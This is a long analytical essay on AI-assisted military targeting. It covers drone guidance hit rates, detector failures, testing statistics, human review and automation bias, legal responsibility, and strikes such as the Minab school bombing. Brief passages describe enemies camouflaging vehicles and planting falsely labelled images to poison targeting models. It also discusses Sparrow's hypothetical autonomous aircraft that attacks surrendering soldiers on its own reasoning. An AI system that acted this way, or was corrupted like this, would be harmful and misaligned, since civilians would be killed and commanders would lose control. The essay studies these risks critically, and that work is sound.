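The best-known figures from combat are hit rates for small drones. In early 2025, CSIS reported that autonomous navigation in the last part of the flight raised the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Breaking Defense (2025) extrapolated from this gain that killing power would increase twelvefold if Ukraine met its buying plans.

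CSIS gathered its evidence from interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers, not from a controlled trial. The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. CSIS reports that highly skilled operators hit their targets 30–50% of the time without the software, so it would roughly double their hit rate, well short of the three- or fourfold headline gain. Landing within a reasonable radius counted as a "hit". Most importantly, a person had already chosen the target, so these rates measure steering and resistance to jamming, not whether the software can tell a military truck from a civilian one.

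### New places and deliberate deception

A detector learns whatever distinguishes the objects in its training images, including incidental lighting and background. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), at Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory, studied this problem in aerial images. Their paper, *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, lists road layout, vehicle types, camera angle, lighting and resolution among the differences that make a detector perform worse in a new place. Infrared cameras help at night, but their images also vary with weather, altitude and the sensor itself, according to *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026).

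Testing can hide such a weakness. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, imagine a weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe. Engineers adjust it each time it fails a test, which raises its test scores but makes it perform worse in the tropics.

Enemies also deliberately change what a detector sees. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), camouflage cut one detector's score from 99.5 to 38.2. The experiment used edited photographs, and real paint filmed by a moving camera might work less well. Decoys exploit the opposite error, in which the detector mistakes a worthless object for a target. Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and fake guns, and a decoy beside a house could draw a strike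 onto the people inside.

CSIS reports both that decoys confuse recognition software and that the software identifies decoys that fool the human eye. Both may be true at different times. Ukrainian engineers retrain their software on new footage as the enemy's tricks change, so a model may recognise last month's decoys but mistake new ones for real targets.

Retraining also gives an enemy a way to corrupt a model. Some Ukrainian developers train on open-source pictures, including ones from social media, where an enemy could plant images with false labels. Large collections are hard to check. The company Enabled Intelligence plans to train targeting models for swarms on 500,000 hours of drone footage from Ukraine (Hale, 2026, *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*), which would take one person 57 years to watch without a break. People can also weaken training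 data by mistake, as Israeli analysts did when they discarded records of harmless objects that the Gospel could have learned from.

Most weapons software does not change after engineers finish training it. A *continual-learning* system would keep adjusting itself in the field. In Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, Ayeza Areej of the Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies in Islamabad argues that approval means much less for such a weapon, because it certifies the system as it was when tested. An enemy could also feed it misleading experiences. Areej concedes that neither of the year's two much-discussed drone cases in Ukraine involved a weapon that learned in battle.

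Zvook's drone-detection network already faces a milder form of this problem. When a new kind of drone appears, its engineers need about a week to collect enough recordings, and then they update every listening station remotely. If they tested each update for months, the network would miss the new drone in the meantime. Armies must update their software to keep up with the enemy, but weekly updates leave them little time to test it before they use it in war.

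### When several weapons act together

Drones in a swarm share what they detect and divide the targets among themselves. In early 2025, CSIS found only small experiments with swarms in Ukraine, though Russia's V2U drones may already go further.

When drones share reports, mistakes can become more or less likely, depending on the rule for combining the reports. Suppose each drone has a 2% chance of misidentifying a given civilian car. If three drones look at it and two must agree, the chance of a mistaken attack falls to about 0.12%. If ten drones look and a single report is enough, the chance rises to about 18%.

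Both figures assume that the drones make mistakes independently. Drones that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake about the same car, particularly if they approach from the same side. Three matching reports may then be little more reliable than one, in which case the 2% barely falls. A fault in the shared software could also affect every attack the swarm makes, rather than only one.

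A swarm is also harder to test than a single drone because its behavior changes when it loses members, when jamming cuts some of its links, or when two drones produce conflicting outputs. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) similarly argues, about command software, that established military tests rely on the assumption that a system will work if each of its parts works, which becomes less reliable once the parts adapt to one another.

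### How many tests are enough?

Imagine that a weapon passes every one of n tests in which it meets a civilian vehicle and should leave it alone. Its true failure rate might still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, gives the bound for small tests. The failure rate could still be as high as 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure, and as high as 5.8% after 50.

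To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure, or roughly 47,000 if there is a single failure. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) warns that smaller tests may miss the fault altogether. A weapon that fails once in 10,000 encounters has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 tests without failing. A rate of 1 in 10,000 is a reasonable standard to ask for. At that rate, the detector in the earlier example would flag about one civilian vehicle for every 96 military ones, if it still found 95% of the military vehicles.

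The tests must also be independent. The European trial used 3,316 frames, but they came from 80 videos, and frames from one video show the same vehicles in the same light. They therefore provide much less evidence than 3,316 independent tests would. Eighty independent tests without an error would show only that the error rate is likely to be below 3.7%.

Simulation can easily supply 30,000 runs, but the runs have to resemble the place where the weapon will be used. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that existing test cases often do not match the mix of situations in the real operating environment. For example, a large test set full of sunny roads gives little evidence of how a system will perform in fog.

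Running more trials cannot establish how reliably an autonomous weapon will perform against an enemy who changes tactics after testing ends, because the trials did not include the new tactics. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) distinguishes this problem from statistical imprecision, which testers can reduce by running more trials, although halving the margin of error takes about four times as many.

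Armies can make narrower claims about a weapon's reliability. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* recommends limiting a system to missions whose conditions its testers have covered, introducing it in stages, and monitoring it in use, so that the decision to field it stays under review. An attack drone, for example, could be limited to a small area, a short flight and a type of target that civilians do not own. Monitoring would work poorly for a drone that has no radio link and destroys itself on impact.

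### Rules for weapons that learn

Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who work at Harvard University and the US Army War College, want regulation to be based on how these systems behave. They describe five categories of risk. Two concern the systems themselves: failures that nobody notices in use, and decisions that operators cannot understand or audit. A third is faster arms races and greater instability, for instance when a state fields drone swarms without testing them properly. The other two affect universities and companies, where military demands could restrict what researchers publish and draw civilian experts into weapons work. These last two have little to do with whether a weapon hits the right target, but they relate to the paper's second purpose, which is to protect AI research.

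They propose extra oversight for any system that meets two criteria:

1. It needs machine learning to function, and this brings risks such as misidentifying targets, escalating unpredictably, drifting after deployment or getting worse in unfamiliar places.
2. It helps to select targets or apply force, or advises on doing so, with some degree of autonomy, whether or not a person oversees it.

This definition covers different systems from the Red Cross definition. It includes Maven and Lavender but excludes landmines and the Harpy, which tracks its targets in a simple and predictable way. The division is sensible for judging reliability, because changed conditions can cause the same problems for a learned detector whether it steers a drone or fills a target list for an officer. However, the first criterion is less exact than it looks. Nearly every neural network performs worse in unfamiliar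 places, so in practice the test may simply be whether a system uses machine learning.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend international validation standards that set minimum performance when conditions change and require a record of failures that appear only after deployment. They would prioritize measured performance over the ability to explain a model's decisions. They also note that US policy requires a new review after a "substantial" update but doesn't define the word. However, they don't propose an acceptable error rate, and they would leave the standards to a voluntary group of states whose members would each test their own weapons.

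They also recommend banning AI from nuclear launch decisions, banning AI systems that give orders to soldiers, clarifying when civilian data centres and models become lawful targets, and keeping civilian research separate from military work.

### Soldiers make mistakes too

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that a machine only has to be better than the people it replaces. In 1988, for example, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. CSIS reports that even well-trained drone operators often get confused in Ukrainian towns, and they contend with fatigue, fear and video that can lag by two or three seconds.

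This is a good argument for comparing the two, but the published tests do not do so. Neither of the 2026 detector studies tested soldiers on the same pictures. The Ukrainian hit rates compare drones with and without guidance software, but the pilots without it also had to contend with jamming. Some pilots now fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect (Molloy, *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*). Comparing the software with these pilots would be fairer than comparing it with pilots who have lost their video to jamming.

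A fair trial comparing people with software would give both the same scenes, with as many civilians as the real area contains, and the same few seconds to decide. It would let both decline to shoot, and would count the targets they missed as well as the civilians they attacked. The scenes would need to move and include some history, because still photographs would favour the software. For example, a soldier who has watched a road all morning may know that the same white van brings bread every day.

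Even then, the number of people killed by mistake would depend on the number of attacks as well as the error rate. If software halved the rate of mistaken attacks but allowed an army to make four times as many attacks, the army would kill twice as many people by mistake. The trial should also include a person working with the software, because most armed forces say they intend to use it that way.

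## Does human approval of a strike amount to human control?

A person who approves a strike controls it only if they could recognize a mistaken strike and stop it. They need time to examine the target and information from a source other than the software that proposed it. They also need to know what mistakes the software tends to make. And they need the authority to refuse, which has little effect if commanders replace officers who refuse too often.

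Extra review time does not make up for poor information. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, published in War on the Rocks, repeats a report that an algorithm identified the school US forces struck in Iran, and that human oversight missed the error. If the coordinates came from an outdated military database, as preliminary findings suggest, a reviewer who checked the building against that database would have found it listed as a target, however long the review took. With a recent photograph, the reviewer might have spotted the mistake quickly.

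Long experience with reliable software can make a reviewer less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research in which people trusted an aid's mistakes more often when the aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 200 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to check the next one carefully.

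Human control does not guarantee fewer deaths, because people with the authority to refuse a strike can also overrule software when it is right. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

### "Meaningful control" and "appropriate judgment"

Campaigners proposed "meaningful human control" as a principle before anyone had worked out what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), drawing on theories of free will and moral responsibility. They hold that having a person in the loop is not enough, since that person may just press a button whenever a light comes on. Their account has two conditions, tracking and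 tracing.

*Tracking* means that the whole system, people and machines together, responds to the moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose a commander would call off an attack if children were at the target. The system tracks that reason if it would hold fire whenever children were there, including in situations that never came up in testing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that sorted its pictures of wolves and huskies correctly, but did so by tracking the snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

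*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system both understands what it can do and realises that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what it can do. In that case no single person meets both requirements, so nobody is in control, even if an officer approved every strike.

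A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack meets both conditions, so an attack can be under meaningful control and still be wrong. The account also does not specify whose reasons count or how reliably a system must respond to them, so two governments could accept the definition and still disagree about most weapons.

US Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgment long before an attack, for example when deciding to switch on a ship's gun, and the appropriate level may be low. The disarmament researcher Kerstin Vignard, quoted by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, considers "judgment" more passive and prefers "control" because "control" implies that people are responsible for each individual attack. But the Delft account also accepts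 decisions made well in advance. Its main advantage over the US phrase is that an investigator can check whether its conditions were met, for example whether the weapon would have held fire if children had been there.

### How often do people follow bad advice?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by features such as wing shape. After five practice rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with part of the picture hidden. In most rounds, they then saw a teammate's suggested answer, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their own. The suggestions were right or wrong at random.

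People least familiar with AI had a 19% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 29% for those with middling familiarity and 22% for the most familiar. A little knowledge apparently made people more trusting than none or a lot. Because the advice was often right, these figures measure the AI's influence and not automation bias itself. Skill also mattered, as people who got every practice aircraft right changed 18% of their answers after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

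In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer suggested by the AI in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18%, according to a statistical model that adjusted for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

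Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The 45% is probably far too high. The AI gave cadets correct advice in roughly half of 516 trials, so the 229 recorded rejections would mean they rejected nearly nine in ten correct suggestions. Since cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, many had probably given the right answer already and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a cadet's first answer.

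A study with Israeli military personnel came closer to real targeting. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a military decision-support system and ran two experiments with 2,015 participants. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when the researchers provided more detailed information. Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that they found no evidence of automation bias, but he warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

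The result is good evidence that soldiers do not naturally trust a machine more than a colleague. It is weaker evidence that they would catch the machine's mistakes, because a reviewer can trust software less than a colleague and still approve nearly everything the software proposes. A reader commenting on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the study, also wondered whether the participants would have acted differently without researchers watching.

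In two simulations described in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, a robot gave participants random advice about which figures were enemies, and their accuracy fell by about 20%. They were less willing to change their minds about civilian allies than about enemies, so bad advice to shoot may be less persuasive than bad advice to hold fire.

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from an American advocacy group, claims that automation bias and short decision times "systematically transform nominal supervision into rubber-stamping". The experiments do not support "systematically", but their conditions differed from wartime targeting. In the aircraft tests, participants made up their own minds before they saw any advice, whereas an officer reviewing a list from Lavender starts with the software's answer. The cadets took only about 12 minutes to complete the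 whole survey, so they did not face the fatigue of a wartime night shift. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, found that tired people became more confident in their false alarms.

Working with colleagues doesn't necessarily stop people from following wrong automated cues. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes tests in which flight crews received such cues. These crews followed them more often than crews with paper checklists did, and talked to each other less before deciding.

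### The Patriot deaths of 2003

None of these experiments tested the effect of training soldiers to rely on the machine. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing the Tornado's two crew members and the F/A-18's pilot. Patriot's software tracks objects in the air and is supposed to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy missiles.

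Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. An automated aid first misidentified the aircraft, and the established practice of favouring automatic settings made it easier for that error to lead to a launch. The crews could in principle have held fire, but much of what they knew about the aircraft came from the system that had misidentified it.

Such a crew may show no personal bias, because it is doing what its organisation taught it to do. Kahn and colleagues make the same point about decision-support software. If an army's procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders, and testing individual officers for automation bias would not reveal it.

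### Eighty-six seconds per target

The United States claimed a pace of 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. That is one target every 86 seconds, though each reviewer has longer if several work at once. The table also shows the later average of about 430 targets a day.

| Reviewers on duty | Time per target at 1,000 a day | Time per target at 430 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 3 minutes |
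| 5 | 7 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 67 minutes |

The calculation assumes that one person reviews each target and that nobody takes a break. If two people had to check every target, the time for each review would halve. Keeping 20 reviewers on duty around the clock would take 60 people on eight-hour shifts. The actual staffing is not public, and staff may have reviewed many of the targets before the campaign began, so the pace alone does not show that the reviews were careless.

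The share of recommendations that reviewers refuse would be more informative than the length of each review. If one recommendation in ten is wrong and reviewers refuse only one in a hundred overall, they approve at least nine in ten of the wrong ones, however long they take.

The best-known evidence of hurried review is an Israeli officer's statement that he spent 20 seconds on each Lavender target, mainly to check that it was a man. At that rate, one officer could clear all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or some five working weeks. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of seconds-long reviews were "likely incorrect". They cite a December 2024 Washington Post investigation and say the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted.

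Other accounts describe a fuller procedure. According to the NZ Herald, analysts vet recommendations from Israeli targeting software, and a senior officer adds those they approve to a target bank. According to an article in the legal journal *JUSTICE*, only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. But neither source gives the length of a review, and an analyst and a senior officer could both sign off in half a minute. The 20-second figure is credible for some reviews, but it should not be treated as the average, because one officer cannot show how long his colleagues took. If Kahn and colleagues are right about the confidence levels, the most important human decision came earlier, when commanders chose the score at which a man became a target.

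Even a careful review of every strike would not limit the number of strikes, which Shereshevsky considers the deeper risk. The law of armed conflict permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often left such targets alone, sometimes because they lacked the capacity to attack them all. Software that finds targets faster increases that capacity, so the destruction could be far greater than before even if every approval were sound.

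Shereshevsky and the lawyer Yuval Shany suggest presuming that a software-assisted strike is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Shereshevsky admits that defenders might respond by hiding more soldiers among civilians. He also leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software.

### Control before launch

In missile defence or under jamming, people may have no chance to approve each attack. Defenders of autonomy say people can exercise control earlier, by limiting where a weapon operates, for how long and against what. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a version of this argument by the scholar Roorda, who holds that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before releasing the weapon. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, argues that a person must decide on each attack shortly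 before it happens.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control an attack without being close to it, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. Before launch, a general would have to judge whether the weapon could operate lawfully in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether staff could switch it off in time, and a rule requiring commanders to know all this does not ensure that they do.

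How much control a commander has over an approved strike depends on what can change after launch. A commander who sends a drone against tanks in one empty square kilometre for ten minutes can foresee nearly everything that matters. If the drone may search 100 square kilometres for six hours, refugees may arrive or the enemy may surrender, and without a link nobody can send it new instructions. Approval in advance is therefore a much more convincing form of control for a ship's gun, which the crew can switch off, than for a drone that loses its link over a town.

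Jamming can also cause autonomous systems to fail. In May 2026 a Ukrainian drone hit an oil facility in Latvia by mistake. TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano* says one possible explanation is that Russian jamming disrupted the drone's autonomous systems.

### Britain and its allies reconsider

Britain's 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In February 2026 the Ministry of Defence began reviewing its rules on autonomous systems, arguing that they were outdated. At the end of May, the armed forces minister, Al Carns, told the Financial Times that it must be possible to remove the human when necessary, because Britain's adversaries would not follow the same limits. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that British officials were considering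 lifting requirements that people always choose targets, and that other NATO countries were debating whether to relax similar constraints. A senior American special operations officer urged troops to be careful that AI "will deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

According to a Greek report on the interview, Carns maintained that his position was consistent with government policy and said that some British missile systems could already find and attack targets with limited human intervention. The policy's wording supports the first claim, because "involvement" need not mean choosing or approving each target, and almost any arrangement could be "appropriate" in some context.

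His argument about adversaries, that an enemy's lack of restraint is a reason to drop human approval, holds only where approval puts a force at a disadvantage in battle, as it can in missile defence or under heavy jamming. An air force that planned a strike on a fixed headquarters the day before would gain little by skipping a ten-minute review.

Debate about removing people from targeting decisions can also distract from how little they may do while they are still involved. Dorsey (2026) argues in *Testing the Limits* that AI companies' promises about fully autonomous weapons similarly divert attention from the decision-support systems they are helping to build. Britain's Ministry of Defence is buying such systems too. In January 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*, it named 26 companies to develop them for its Asgard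 programme, which is meant to help the army find and strike targets faster.

In early December, defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that weapons which detect, select and engage targets must provide for "context-appropriate" human involvement, as UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports. That qualification leaves open whether a person must choose each target.

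## Who is responsible when an AI-assisted attack kills civilians?

A person who approves a strike may have had no real chance to spot a mistake, so their approval does not settle who should answer for the deaths. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a deeper version of this problem, which he called the "responsibility gap", in learning machines generally. He argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they know enough about its behaviour to control it. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. Society must then either do without such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

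Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered, and does so for reasons of its own, without any malfunction. His argument has four premises:

1. An army fights justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmer cannot, because the programmer could not foresee this attack and may have warned the army that the aircraft was unpredictable.
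3. The commander cannot, because the commander sent the aircraft but did not choose to attack those soldiers.
4. The machine cannot, because it does not suffer and so nobody can punish it.

If all four are true, using the aircraft is wrong no matter how well it usually performs. Sparrow compares the aircraft to a child soldier, who acts too independently for an officer to control fully but is too young to be blamed.

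### The decision to take a risk

An engineer can be responsible for a death without foreseeing that particular death. A company that sells cars with faulty brakes is responsible for the crashes they cause, even though it cannot know which drivers will crash. Similarly, engineers who know that their detector mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for military ones know that it will misidentify some, even if they cannot predict which. They share the blame for the result if they hide that error rate, but if they disclose it, most of the responsibility passes to whoever uses the weapon on a busy road. Sparrow's premise about the programmer holds only for kinds of failure that reasonable testing would not have revealed.

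The premise about the commander has a similar weakness, because deploying an unpredictable weapon is a choice. Someone who lets a vicious dog loose in a playground is to blame if it bites a child, even though the dog chooses which one. A commander who sends a drone over a town, knowing that it cannot reliably tell lorries from missile launchers, has chosen to put the drivers at risk. How much blame the commander deserves depends on what the army said about the weapon. If testers reported an error rate of 0.2% and the true rate was 10%, more of the blame belongs to the testers and the officials who approved the weapon.

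Sparrow anticipated this reply. He accepted that officers answer for the risk that an ordinary weapon goes astray, but thought this became unfair as machines made more of their own decisions. That may be right about an aircraft that weighs reasons and decides to kill prisoners, but no weapon known to be in service does this. The Harpy, for instance, homes in on radar transmissions, and an officer can know this before launching it.

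Some deaths would still be nobody's fault, because even a well-tested weapon, used carefully in a suitable place, will occasionally kill a civilian. An ordinary bomb with a faulty fin will too, but few people conclude that armies must give up bombs. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that such cases should be judged by whether the weapon distributes the risk of death fairly, for example between soldiers and civilians. This seems a better test than Sparrow's first premise, which would rule out much of ordinary warfare along with autonomous weapons.

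In 2015, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested another way to close the responsibility gap, in which a senior figure accepts responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Victims would then know whom to hold to account. But a volunteer may not deserve blame for something they could not have prevented, so the arrangement works better as a duty to explain, resign or pay than as grounds for imprisonment.

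Decision-support systems leave no responsibility gap in Sparrow's sense, because a person makes the formal decision. But the political theorist Elke Schwarz, quoted by Arab News, says that although people will still be responsible for mistakes, AI will obscure their sense of that responsibility. She says this can make them more willing to use force.

### Blame, guilt, state responsibility and compensation

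Moral blame depends on what a person knew, what they could have done and how much care they took. Many people can be to blame at once, whether or not a court agrees. Legal responsibility depends on narrower questions, so a person can be morally to blame for a killing, and a state legally liable for it, even when nobody is guilty of a crime.

War-crimes law punishes individuals, normally only for what they meant to do or knew would happen. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive. The treaty defines knowledge as awareness that something exists or will happen in the ordinary course of events. An officer who knows only that a drone has a 2% chance of choosing the wrong car probably doesn't have that knowledge. An officer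 who honestly mistakes a school for a barracks has not intended to attack civilians, even if the mistake was careless.

The bar is high because a conviction can mean decades in prison and soldiers often decide with poor information. Some courts have lowered it slightly. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness, meaning consciously taking an unreasonable risk, when it convicted Stanislav Galić over attacks on civilians in Sarajevo. Militaries usually treat carelessness as a disciplinary matter. After an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the US military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges. It argued that the strike was not a war crime because it was unintentional.

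*Command responsibility* can make officers guilty of crimes they did not order. Under the Rome Statute, military commanders are guilty if they knew or should have known that their forces were committing crimes, or were about to, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Proving that a commander should have known is easier than proving that they knew. But the doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and a drone cannot commit one. If the officer who approved a strike made an honest mistake, that officer committed no crime, so the commander is not guilty under this doctrine.

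*State responsibility* generally does not require a guilty mind. A state is liable when its conduct breaches an international duty, and its conduct includes the acts of its armed forces. One duty is to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Suppose one office fails to update a map, another skips a check and a third works too fast to notice. Perhaps no one involved committed a crime, but together the failures can put the state in breach, and it then owes reparation. It does not owe reparation for every civilian death, because the law permits some incidental harm and may excuse an error that every feasible check failed to catch.

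Victims still find it very hard to get compensation. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives sued the US government and companies that had built the ship's combat system. An American appeals court rejected the suit in 1992, ruling that the law shielded both the government and the companies from such claims arising from combat. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars for the victims' families, without admitting liability.

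Manufacturers therefore have little reason to fear a lawsuit from a family in Iraq, at least in the United States. Another American rule generally protects a contractor whose product met government-approved specifications, provided the company disclosed the dangers it knew about. This requirement gives software companies some reason to warn their military customers.

In *War Torts* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that states should pay when their autonomous weapons seriously violate the law of armed conflict, even if no person intended the violation. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer has to pay, without any finding of criminal guilt. In a 2022 article, she extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful attacks and from any weapon. Under this broader version, a family would have to show that an attack had harmed them, but not what an officer was thinking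 or how an algorithm worked.

No treaty creates such a system, and states have little incentive to agree to one that would make them pay for lawful attacks. A rich country might also treat the payments as a cost of war. Still, regular payments would give its government a financial reason to reduce error rates. The system would also need separate investigations, because a state could compensate families without finding out why its software had failed.

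### The school in Minab

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Most of the children who died were boys, although many reports call it a girls' school. In early April, the local prosecutor gave a final toll of 156: 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*).

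Other counts differ. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. KEYT reports that Iranian state media claimed 168 children and 14 adults died. The prosecutor's figure is the most credible because it breaks down the dead by category, roughly matches the American reporting, and comes from an Iranian official, who had no obvious reason to understate the toll.

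The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) showed that the building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, and that it later had public entrances, a painted sports field and pink and blue walls. Yet it was still coded as a military target in the data the Defense Intelligence Agency passed to Central Command. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that an American analyst had recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

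Officials involved in the Defense Department's investigation blame this old intelligence, a rushed schedule, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and too much reliance on AI. No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the site, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Three sources told CNN that the platform used to develop targets contained alerts about outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said that the military, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to check the intelligence again.

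The United States has not officially confirmed that AI played a part in this strike. In mid-September Arab News noted that the US had not disclosed whether AI was used, although Admiral Cooper had acknowledged "a variety of advanced AI tools" in the campaign as a whole. Days later, Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* cited officials who knew the investigation as saying that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and that it had not. The officials are anonymous but had direct knowledge, so AI was probably involved. Nothing published shows that Maven malfunctioned or supports the earlier claim that an algorithm picked out the school.

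Palantir responded that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If that was the agreed division of work, staff were relying on a check that Palantir had never promised. Unlike in the case of Sparrow's aircraft, no machine made a surprising choice at Minab, and several people are to blame, including whoever ignored the warnings and whoever set the pace of the campaign.

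Criminal guilt is harder to establish. If the officers who approved the target believed it was a Revolutionary Guard facility, they did not intend to attack a school. The reported warnings could support a case for recklessness, depending on what they contained and who saw each one. A notice that thousands of records are old is much weaker evidence than a message that this building might have changed use.

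A UN fact-finding mission nevertheless found "reasonable grounds" in September to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in Lamerd, where a second strike killed 22 people. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. According to Zee News, the White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which received the mission's report, and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. To act, the International Criminal Court would probably need either Iran's consent or a referral from the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

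The case against the state is much stronger. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The later reporting supports this, because ordinary satellite images showed the playground and an analyst had already noticed changes. Wes Bryant, a former Defense Department adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that old imagery is common in operations and is only where a targeter's work starts. The failure to check the old imagery is therefore more damning than its use.

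It is uncertain whether anyone will present this case officially. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials meant to hold back the findings until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, and no release has been reported since. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completing it. But the Pentagon still called the investigation "ongoing", although unnamed officials said it had been nearly complete for several months.

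### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack that had killed three US soldiers. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, died in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim when a missile hit a parked car near him. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), from a joint investigation with The Independent, suggests that he was the first civilian killed in an AI-assisted strike whose death the US military had acknowledged causing.

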